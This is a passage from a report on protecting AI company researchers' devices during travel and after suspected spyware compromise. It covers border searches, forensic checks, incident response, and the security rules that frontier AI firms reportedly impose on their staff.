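| A foreigner entering the United States with such a device | Ask the lawyer, but expect that refusal may end the trip | Officers can turn the traveller away |
| A country where refusal is a crime or might lead to detention | Comply with the order | The company has to treat everything on the device as lost |

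She should first ask whether the officer is making a request or giving an order, and under what power. She should also mention that the device belongs to her employer and contains confidential business information. If it holds correspondence with lawyers, she should say so and identify the files, because the American directive requires officers to separate such material before they search it.

If she decides to unlock the device, she should offer to type the passcode herself. An officer may insist on knowing the passcode, so she shouldn't use it for anything else. She should note the time, the officers' names or numbers, and whether anyone took the device away or connected a cable to it.

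A researcher whose phone is searched at the border must not lie, delete files or enter a code that erases it. Samuel Tunick, an American activist, faces up to five years in prison because prosecutors say he gave officers a code that wiped his phone during a search at Atlanta airport in January 2025. His lawyers admit that he gave the officers a code to protect his data, but they do not admit that it deleted anything. He has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *US man facing charges after allegedly providing a passcode* (2026).

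An expert quoted in Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026) thinks travellers who erase a device before the journey could argue strongly that they weren't trying to defeat an imminent search. The argument is even stronger for a company that routinely gives every traveller a clean loaner device, because it made that choice long before any officer took an interest. A foreigner may still attract suspicion with an empty phone, which is one reason to leave some ordinary trip messages and documents on it.

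If an officer takes the device out of the researcher's sight, she should stop using it, even if the officer returns it within minutes and it seems to work normally. She should then call the company from another phone so it can close the trip account before anyone uses a session copied from the device.

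## Handling a suspected compromise and devices back from a trip

When a border officer has held a traveller's phone for ten minutes, the traveller usually can't tell whether anyone tampered with it. The security team faces the same uncertainty when it gets a strange alert or a warning from Apple. It has to act before it knows whether an attack happened, so it should decide in advance how much weight to give each signal.

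### What each signal is worth

| Signal | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat notification from Apple | Someone targeted this person with commercial spyware | Whether the attack worked, and who was behind it | Treat the person's devices as compromised |
| EDR alert on a laptop | A program did something unusual | Whether it was an attack or ordinary engineering work | Isolate the laptop if the program touched credentials |
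| Odd crash records on a phone | A program failed in a rare way | Whether an attacker caused the failure | Save the records and look for a second sign |
| Broken seal | Something disturbed the casing | Whether it was wear or tampering | Leave the device off and have it inspected |
| Device taken out of sight by officials | They had an opportunity | Whether they used it | Stop using it and close its accounts |

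Apple describes its notifications as high-confidence alerts that someone has targeted the recipient individually, but says its investigations can never be certain. It doesn't disclose what triggered an alert, because attackers could use that to avoid detection. Google and Meta also warn users about attacks.

A notification doesn't prove that the attack worked. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) says forensic checks have confirmed many infections among recipients, but that only such a check can show whether an attack succeeded. Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that the threat researcher Costin Raiu verified several of the alerts Apple sent in autumn 2026, but had so far found no signs of compromise in the logs.

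Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told German politicians who received alerts to assume that their devices might be compromised, even though it did not know whether the attacks had succeeded, as Hindustan Times' *Germany warns prominent public figures about possible iPhone hack* reports. An AI company should do the same, because losing a few days of work to a false alarm is less harmful than missing an infection that could lead to the theft of a training method.

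France's CERT-FR warns that Apple's notification can arrive a few months after the compromise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France Warns Apple Users of New Spyware Campaign* (2025). CERT-FR also says the alert concerns at least one device linked to the person's iCloud account, so the security team should examine her iPad and Mac as well as her phone.

Attackers can fake these warnings. Any warning that includes a request to click a link, install something or give a password is fake. To check a warning, the recipient can sign in to her Apple Account page from another device, typing the address herself. A genuine notification appears at the top of the page.

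### How investigators examine a phone

No security app can inspect a whole phone, so investigators mostly use records that the phone keeps for other purposes. On an iPhone, the main ones are an encrypted backup, which includes messages and the times when files changed, and a system diagnostics file, which includes logs of crashes and running programs. Investigators search these records for known traces of spyware, such as a web address or program name found in an earlier case.

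The Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT) is a free program that automates much of this work. It decrypts an iPhone backup, extracts records from the phone's databases and logs, and puts them in chronological order. It then compares them with a list of known traces of compromise, which can include websites, email addresses, files, programs and apps. Each entry in the list can match only one value, according to Mobile Verification Toolkit's *Indicators of Compromise (IOCs)*, so MVT can't automatically search for a suspicious combination of harmless-looking events, which a specialist has to find in the timeline.

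MVT's documentation warns that public lists of traces can't establish that a phone is clean. One reason is that spyware makers can read the lists too. Access Now, a non-profit that runs a digital security helpline, says in *Apple threat notifications and spyware* that the leading makers test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. It also says that an app reporting a "clean" phone has only failed to find the few traces it checks for.

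Traces of an infection can also disappear. iPhones keep a file called shutdown.log, which lists programs that delayed the phone from turning off. Versions of Pegasus and Predator from before 2023 left traces there. In iOS 26, released in September 2025, each restart overwrote the file and erased evidence of old infections. *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* (Frielingsdorf, 2026) explains that Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2. Newer versions of Pegasus and Predator leave no trace in the file, so even an intact log may contain no evidence of a recent attack.

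Android's ordinary logs last even less time, because the phone keeps overwriting them. In May 2026, Google introduced a better source, Intrusion Logging, as part of Advanced Protection Mode. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that it records unlocks, app installations and removals, commands sent from a connected computer, and the servers the phone contacts. Once a day the phone encrypts the log with the user's key and stores it in her Google account, where Google can't read it.

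Intrusion Logging is especially useful after a border search. If officers unlock a phone, install a monitoring app and later remove it, each step can leave an entry in the log. But the owner has to turn the feature on beforehand, and so far it works only on Google's Pixel phones with Android 16 or later. Amnesty International helped Google design the feature, so its praise isn't independent, but it also reports these limits. A company that issues Pixel loaners should turn on Intrusion Logging when it sets them up.

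### Why most alarms in a large group are false

Suppose 50,000 phones are tested and 5 are infected. The test detects 90 percent of infections and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean phones. It will find 4 or 5 of the infected phones and also flag about 50 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

The same test is much more convincing in a group with more infections. All the figures are illustrative.

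| Infected phones | Real alarms among 50,000 phones | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 50 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 50 | 47 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 450 | 50 | 90 percent |

If a company tested 1,500 phones every month with this test, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. An alarm on the phone of someone who has also received a threat notification therefore deserves more weight than one from a routine scan of all staff. The company should check every alarm against a different kind of evidence. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because whatever harmless app triggered a false alarm would probably trigger another.

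A clean result can also be wrong, because the test can miss an infection. If half the people who receive a notification have an infected phone, a phone that passes this test has about a 9 percent chance of being infected. If the spyware is new and the test detects only 30 percent of infections, that chance is 41 percent. The company should replace the phone of anyone who gets a genuine notification, whatever the test result.

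Reports based on crash data need the same treatment. iVerify stresses that the disputed NICKNAME crashes were rare, putting them below 0.001 percent of crash logs, though its own table gives 0.0016 percent. Both figures are tiny, but attacks are rare too. If a harmless bug caused this crash on one phone in 10,000, iVerify would expect to see it on about five of its 50,000 phones without any attack.

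The crashes appeared only on the phones of likely targets, which would be striking if, as iVerify says, most of its users are ordinary people. But iVerify counts employees of technology companies and government agencies as ordinary users, and it also cites links to such organizations as signs that the affected people were likely targets.

### What to do first

The researcher should stop using the device and call the security team from another phone. She shouldn't mention her suspicion in chat or email on the suspect device, because the attacker may be reading it. If the device is a laptop, the team can use EDR to isolate it from the network without turning it off, since shutting down would erase any malware that exists only in memory.

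CERT-FR advises people who receive an Apple threat notification to keep Apple's original email and not to alter the phone, even by restarting it. The phone may still be recording, so it should stay in a room where nobody discusses work. CERT-FR also recommends restarting phones regularly as a precaution, ideally once a day. Staff can follow both recommendations by restarting their phones routinely but stopping as soon as they suspect an attack.

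Next, the security team uses a clean device to cut off the attacker's access. It should suspend the account first, so that the attacker can't use an open session to undo the team's work. It can then end every session, cancel keys and change passwords. It also has to remove unknown login devices, linked messaging devices and email forwarding rules, since any of these could let the attacker back in. The new keys must not go onto a device that might be compromised, because the LastPass attacker evidently got the replacement keys that way.

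Suspending the account alerts the attacker, so investigators sometimes prefer to watch the intruder first to learn more. Delaying suspension is rarely worth the risk if the account can open research code, because copying a repository may take only seconds.

The team then reviews the account's activity, starting well before the alert. If a notification arrives three months after the compromise and the company keeps login records for only 30 days, the most important records are gone. Keeping them for a year would be safer. The team should look for copied repositories, new access keys, unfamiliar jobs on the servers, and code changes approved in the researcher's name. She can identify which actions were hers.

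She also needs a new device the same day. IT staff should set it up from scratch, because restoring a full backup could bring back malicious files or settings. An attacker who still wants her data could target the new phone too. Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey, said the notification he received in autumn 2026 was his third that year. The company could give her a new number and share it with only a few colleagues.

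The team should promptly tell colleagues whose messages were on the device, using a channel the attacker can't read. It should tell them which projects and dates are involved, and warn them that the attacker may use old conversations to impersonate someone they trust. Some of these colleagues may be targets themselves. Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton says a single notification often starts an investigation that reveals many more cases, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Threat Notifcation Sent to Users in 110 Countries* (2026). The team should therefore check the phones of the researcher's closest collaborators, including those who have received no warning.

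Few companies can examine a phone well on their own, so the security team should call outside specialists on the first day. Apple refers people who receive a threat notification to Access Now's 24-hour helpline, but Access Now mainly serves activists, journalists and other members of civil society, so an AI company should sign a contract with a forensic firm in advance. CERT-FR and the BSI also ask notified people to contact them. Access Now suggests talking to a lawyer before reporting to the authorities, which makes sense for a company with trade secrets on the phone.

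The examination exposes much of the researcher's private life, including messages, call records and photos. MVT's licence forbids using the tool on the data of people who haven't consented. The company should get the researcher's agreement in writing, even for a phone it owns, and have the specialists report only what is relevant to the attack.

### Wiping quickly or keeping the evidence

Wiping a device removes most malware and lets the company use it again, but it also destroys the best chance of learning how the attacker got in, what they took, and whether colleagues face the same attack. Waiting can destroy evidence too. Access Now warns that a phone overwrites data every minute it stays on, and iVerify says the delay between notifying people and collecting their data kept it from getting fuller evidence about the NICKNAME crashes.

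A spare device resolves most of this conflict. The researcher can work on the spare, and the attacker can learn little new about the company from the old phone once the servers reject it and nobody talks near it. The specialists should copy the old phone's data within hours if possible. If they can't, the security team can at least make an encrypted backup.

The team also has to stop scheduled changes to the device, such as the operating system upgrade that hampered the LastPass investigation.

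The company should still wipe some devices at once, including a stolen phone that is unlikely to come back, since nobody will be able to examine it. It should also wipe a laptop that has common criminal malware and no access to sensitive projects, once the team has saved its EDR records. For the few dozen people who can change code near the weights, the company should keep the original device until the investigation ends and then retire it.

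### When a loaner comes back

The returned loaner must not connect to anything the company uses, including the office Wi-Fi, a docking station and a USB port on the traveller's everyday laptop, even to charge. The traveller should switch the loaner off before the journey home, put it in a labelled bag and hand it to the IT staff on her first day back.

Security staff compare the returned device's serial number and seals with the records from before the trip. They confirm that the trip accounts are closed and check the server logs for attempts to log in to them. A login attempt after the traveller switched off her devices is a strong sign that someone stole her credentials.

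A researcher may want to keep notes or photos from the trip. Staff can open the files on an isolated machine and convert them to plain text or simple images, which removes most hidden code, before passing them on. Emailing the originals to her work account could expose her work systems to that code, which the loaner device is meant to prevent.

Examining every loaner would take too much time, so the company can examine all those with a warning sign and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 50 loaners return from a large conference and 5 are compromised. A random sample of 10 has a 69 percent chance of including at least one compromised device. If only one loaner is compromised, the chance is 20 percent, and the examination might still miss the spyware. The sample is useful for discovering a broad campaign, but it doesn't clear the other 40 devices.

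IT staff should wipe all of those too and reinstall the operating system from a clean copy. They should retire any device that has a broken seal, was out of the traveller's sight with officials, or went on a high-risk trip, because reinstalling the system may not remove a hidden component or altered startup software. Retiring 10 sets of a laptop and phone a year would cost $18,000 if each set costs $1,800. The American officials who reportedly threw away their phones before leaving Beijing avoided bringing an infection home, but they could no longer find out whether the phones had been attacked.

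The debrief can take 15 minutes and should happen within two days, while she still remembers details.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When was each device out of your sight, and who had it? | It decides whether to examine or retire the device |
| Did you see any unusual prompts, warnings or restarts? | Investigators can match the times with the logs |
| Did you sign in to any account we didn't set up? | She needs to end those sessions and change the passwords |
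| Did you connect the device to a car, charger, screen or USB drive? | Each one may have stored or taken data |
| Did anyone show unusual interest in your work or ask to stay in touch? | It may be the start of a recruitment attempt or a phishing campaign |

An everyday device that went on an ordinary trip doesn't need the full procedure. The team can check it on an isolated network and replace its access keys before it reconnects. If the debrief reveals a warning sign, the company should treat the device as a suspected compromise.

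### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Most of this procedure depends on people reporting what happened. Servers can't detect that a researcher left her laptop with a stranger, and she may be the only one who knows that she approved a login she hadn't started. If she expects to lose her bonus for admitting it, she has a reason to wait and hope nothing happens.

An early report can stop an attack before it does serious damage. The Safe{Wallet} attackers took about two weeks to get from the developer's laptop to the website, so a report on the first day could have ended their access before they reached Bybit's money. The developer may not have realised that anything was wrong, so a promise of leniency might not have been enough to prompt a report. Staff also need to know which events to report, including ones that seem trivial.

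The promise should cover honest mistakes and broken rules, such as signing in to a private cloud account on a loaner, but not deliberate theft or lying to investigators. To address concerns that this makes people careless, the company can respond to repeated mistakes with training or reduced access. It should explain beforehand that suspending an account after a report is routine, because otherwise it will feel like a punishment. Leaving someone without a phone for a week will discourage future reports as much as a reprimand would.

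Most reports will turn out to be false alarms, and the security team should thank people for those too. The team can track how many reports it receives and how long people wait before making them. If a company with 1,500 employees gets no reports in a year, its staff are probably not reporting things they notice.

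## What frontier AI companies are reported to require of staff

AI companies don't disclose most of their security rules for staff. Outsiders learn about them from company statements, legal filings and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed people. Companies choose which measures to announce and seldom show how well those measures work. False claims in a legal filing can bring penalties, but a criminal complaint gives only the prosecution's side. Unnamed employees can describe rules a company would rather not discuss, though readers often can't tell how many people a rule covers or whether it is still in force.

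### OpenAI: who may know what

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* attributes the account to several people close to OpenAI. The main change was "information tenting", which gives employees access only to the projects they are cleared for. For example, while OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

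Some staff found the early rules almost impossible to work with. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person's complaint that "you either had everything or nothing", and adds that OpenAI later refined the approach. All-or-nothing access can also weaken security, because a manager has to give an engineer who needs one document access to the whole project.

OpenAI also reportedly introduced fingerprint scans for parts of its offices and took some systems offline. Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on how isolated these systems are. McKay writes that the most sensitive technology is on computers that never connect to the internet, while The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes internal systems that stay offline unless someone approves a connection. OpenAI may do both. The difference matters because an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop might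 reach a system through an approved connection, but can't reach one that has no connection.

OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a specific incident. One person close to its security team told the Financial Times that the DeepSeek episode had made the company "much more rigorous".

A Reuters report from November 2026, republished as NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, makes the tenting look less complete. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

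OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all its code nor the model weights. The two accounts are compatible if tenting covers a few important projects and the shared repository holds most of the rest. In that case, an attacker who compromised an ordinary engineer's laptop could still have copied a great deal.

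Two intrusions support the employees' concern. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and say they used those accounts to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and says it has reduced the risk of similar attacks.

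### OpenAI: devices, training and offices

OpenAI made its clearest statements about employee devices after the TanStack attack, which infected two devices that had not yet received stricter settings. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI introduced those settings in response to an earlier attack. That attack came through a package called Axios at the end of March 2026 and affected a certificate OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps.

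OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a later security campaign that involved more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on its first day. The campaign concerned flaws in the company's systems, and the account includes no rule on staff devices or travel. OpenAI found that some fixes it had approved were not yet running everywhere, which was also the problem with the two infected devices.

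In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's staff training, citing people familiar with it. According to Mint's republished version, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards when they finish. In one training scenario, a spy brings a child to a playground and befriends an employee there. Others deal with bribery and seduction.

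Most of this training is about human intelligence, the threat that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts ranked highest. The only device measure the article mentions is the privacy screen, which keeps people nearby from reading the display but doesn't protect against malware.

OpenAI has also changed its offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report that describes turnstiles, closed-off "tented spaces" and separate areas for public and private meeting rooms. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made a former FBI agent its head of corporate security. The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

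### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the device and trace it to an engineer, whom it fired and reported to the FBI.

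Prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. They allege in their complaint that he returned to the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that the charge doesn't include stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

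Collecting phones at the door would not have stopped this recorder, because it was already in the room. The room had no security camera when someone installed the device, although The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that other cameras had recorded the engineer near it almost a dozen times in September. RAND's level 3 includes closing USB ports on computers to unapproved devices. A company could also block the ports on meeting-room televisions, or at least inspect them regularly.

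Prosecutors also allege that the engineer used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met outside partners. NDTV, citing a court filing, reports that he used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Itineraries need their own access limits, because if an assistant can search every document an employee is allowed to open, anyone on the staff may be able to work out where a colleague will be next month.

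### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is much more specific about devices. It describes the ASL-3 security measures the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It lists six ways an attacker might steal model weights, the first of which is compromising employees' laptops, phones and other devices. All the measures in the table come from the company's own statements.

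| What Anthropic says it uses | What it protects against | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Application allowlisting and endpoint detection and response (EDR) | "Less sophisticated malware" on company devices | How many devices enforce it, and how it treats Python scripts |
| Managed laptop configurations and checks on device health | Missing updates and unsafe settings | Which settings, and how soon staff must install updates |
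| Device authorisation and access rules that depend on context | Logins from unknown devices | Whether a personal phone can ever qualify |
| Physical security keys and session time limits | Stolen passwords and copied session tokens | How long a session lasts |
| A second person's approval for access to weights | An attacker with one employee's account | Whether an attacker could start a job that reads the weights without a request |
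| Limits on outgoing data | Copying weights off the servers | The size of the limit, which Anthropic called preliminary |

Anthropic designed these measures for its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and employees who work for a state. Allowlisting first appears at level 4 of RAND's scale for securing model weights, but adopting it alone doesn't give a company level 4 protection.

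Anthropic planned further work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which implies that the controls did not yet apply everywhere. Outside auditors had reviewed the early design and suggested improvements. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

Anthropic's list of threats includes phones, but none of the measures it describes is specific to them. The device health checks may cover phones as well as laptops. The measures also include no travel rule, though Anthropic presents them as a selection from more than 100 new controls. The document is about model weights, so it says little about how the company protects its unpublished methods. Anthropic's rules may be stricter now than in 2025.

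Anthropic's 2026 share-offering filing names states among the possible attackers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors about people who might get hired under false identities and outsiders who might pressure employees. Constantin quotes the company as saying that applicants with false identities have already targeted it. Companies that sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of, so a warning alone is weak evidence of an attack. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has happened.

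Investors can learn from these passages what Anthropic fears, but not what its staff must do with a laptop or phone. The company told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The newspaper reported that Anthropic had recruited people from the American intelligence community to monitor its own staff.

In late October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems claimed to have hacked Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. In the reply NDTV reported, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the claim about Slack.

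### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. A closed building stops colleagues from overhearing a conversation or reading a whiteboard, but it doesn't protect a laptop that a researcher takes home.

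Most of the evidence on Google concerns the whole company, not its AI division, Google DeepMind. Mint reports that employees at Google and Anthropic have received spy warnings similar to those given to OpenAI staff. Markowsky and White's account of allowlisting on most of Google's endpoints is credible because they led the work, but it doesn't show what DeepMind's researchers use today.

Google also had a serious failure. Linwei Ding, a former engineer, began uploading hundreds of files to a personal cloud account in 2022, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets for China. The 2024 indictment alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. Google learned three days after Ding resigned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of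 a Chinese company.

A company that relies on badge records to find out who is abroad can be fooled in the same way. Comparing those records with login locations would help, unless the traveller also leaves his laptop with the colleague. The case dates from before 2024, so Google may have closed these gaps since.

The clearest report about devices at xAI concerns a 2025 dispute over an order to install tracking software on employees' own computers. The order suggests that some of the chatbot's tutors worked on machines xAI didn't own, though they didn't necessarily have access to research code. xAI has also sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files. A lawsuit like that may discourage other employees from copying files, but it can't prevent the loss that led to it.

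### Chinese companies and their travel controls

Chinese companies reportedly have the strictest travel rules. The Decoder reported in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports and could no longer travel freely outside China. The Chinese authorities had also advised AI specialists to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was essential.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the controls had spread to other private companies. Two articles based on its report describe the controls differently. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes senior researchers handing their passports to their employers because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* describes a requirement to get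 permission before leaving the country and doesn't mention passports. The articles may describe the same policy, since an employer could enforce the permission rule by holding passports.

There is no official list of the jobs the rule covers. Bloomberg's sources said the authorities choose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not only by employer or rank. Under an earlier directive, some engineers had to report trips abroad but could still take them. The Next Web reports that managers sometimes present the passport rule as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, which makes it hard to tell whom a researcher could appeal to. DeepSeek had not commented.

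These controls mainly keep people from leaving or talking. According to The Next Web, Chinese officials feared that researchers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire it, and that a foreign government might detain an executive to gain leverage. A travel ban addresses all three fears. It also protects devices from searches at foreign borders, but not from remote attacks.

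Staff rules can be classified by whether they would help a researcher who is already loyal and discreet. Allowlisting would, because her laptop can still receive a malicious package. Holding her passport would help only by keeping her devices away from foreign officials and hotel rooms, and loaner devices could provide much of that protection while letting her attend a conference abroad. Training about seduction wouldn't protect her devices.

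Travel bans can also drive away the researchers they are meant to keep. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return, and that those at home may leave before they become important enough for a ban to apply.

### Known measures compared with RAND's levels

The table compares the reported measures with the device and travel measures in RAND's two scales. "Company" marks the company's own statement, and "press" marks reporting that relies on unnamed people or internal messages. A blank cell means none of the statements, filings and articles described above mentions the measure, though the company may still use it.

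| Measure and lowest level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google | xAI | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR on devices (1) | | Yes (company) | | | | |
| Centrally managed settings (2) | Stricter settings, introduced in phases (company) | Managed laptops (company) | | | | |
| Physical security keys (2) | | Yes (company) | | | | |
| No access for devices that break the rules (3) | | Health checks and device authorisation (company) | | | | |
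| No personal devices for research (3) | | | | | Some tutors used their own computers (press) | |
| Only approved programs (4) | Limits on new packages (company) | Allowlisting (company) | | Allowlisting on most endpoints (former staff) | | |
| Phones in Lockdown Mode (4) | | | | | | |
| Remote work only from approved places (4) | | | | | | |
| Approval before international travel (4) | | | | | | Required for some staff (press) |
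| Travel limits close to a ban (5) | | | | | | Passports held at DeepSeek and elsewhere (press) |

The table can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's column is the fullest because Anthropic published a long document about its controls, and a company that publishes less may have equally strict rules. A filled cell also doesn't show that a company meets RAND's standard. For instance, OpenAI's limits on newly published packages cover far less than a rule that blocks every unapproved program.

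The measures in the table come from companies and journalists, not legal filings. The complaint about the listening device and Anthropic's share-offering documents describe threats and alleged crimes. The table also omits much of the press reporting on American companies, because it concerns buildings, conversations and access to projects. The reports on project access help show how much a stolen laptop would expose, but not how hard a laptop is to compromise.

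### How to interpret a blank cell

None of these accounts describes loaner devices for trips or Lockdown Mode on phones at an American frontier company. How strongly this suggests that companies lack such rules depends on how likely the rules would be to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of companies require loaners for risky trips and that one in ten of those rules becomes public. A company with no reported rule would still have a 57 percent chance of having one, so the lack of reports would barely lower the estimate.

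Companies like to advertise some security measures, such as physical security keys. If 60 percent of companies used these keys and eight in ten of those mentioned them publicly, the chance that a silent company used them would fall to 23 percent. An assessor should therefore read more into silence about ordinary security measures than into silence about travel.

Rules that affect everyone are also more likely to leak. Bloomberg obtained BlackRock's memo about loaner phones in China, and the Wall Street Journal learned that OpenAI employees must wipe their whiteboards. If an AI company made thousands of employees leave their laptops behind on every trip abroad, a reporter would probably hear about it eventually. A rule for only the 50 people who can change code near the weights could stay secret much longer.

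Companies have some good reasons to keep the details of their security rules secret. An attacker who knew which destinations require a loaner device could plan to meet the researcher somewhere else, and one who knew which EDR product the company uses could test malware against it. Companies have much less reason to hide that a rule exists. A spy who learns that researchers travel with nearly empty laptops has less reason to break into their hotel rooms. Hiding the use of Lockdown Mode also gains little, because a website can detect it.

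A company could tell the public whether it has a policy of lending staff devices for travel, whether personal phones can reach research systems, and what share of its laptops block unapproved programs. This would not reveal its device settings or where its staff travel. Anthropic has already disclosed the share of its staff who work on security, a figure that is at least as sensitive.
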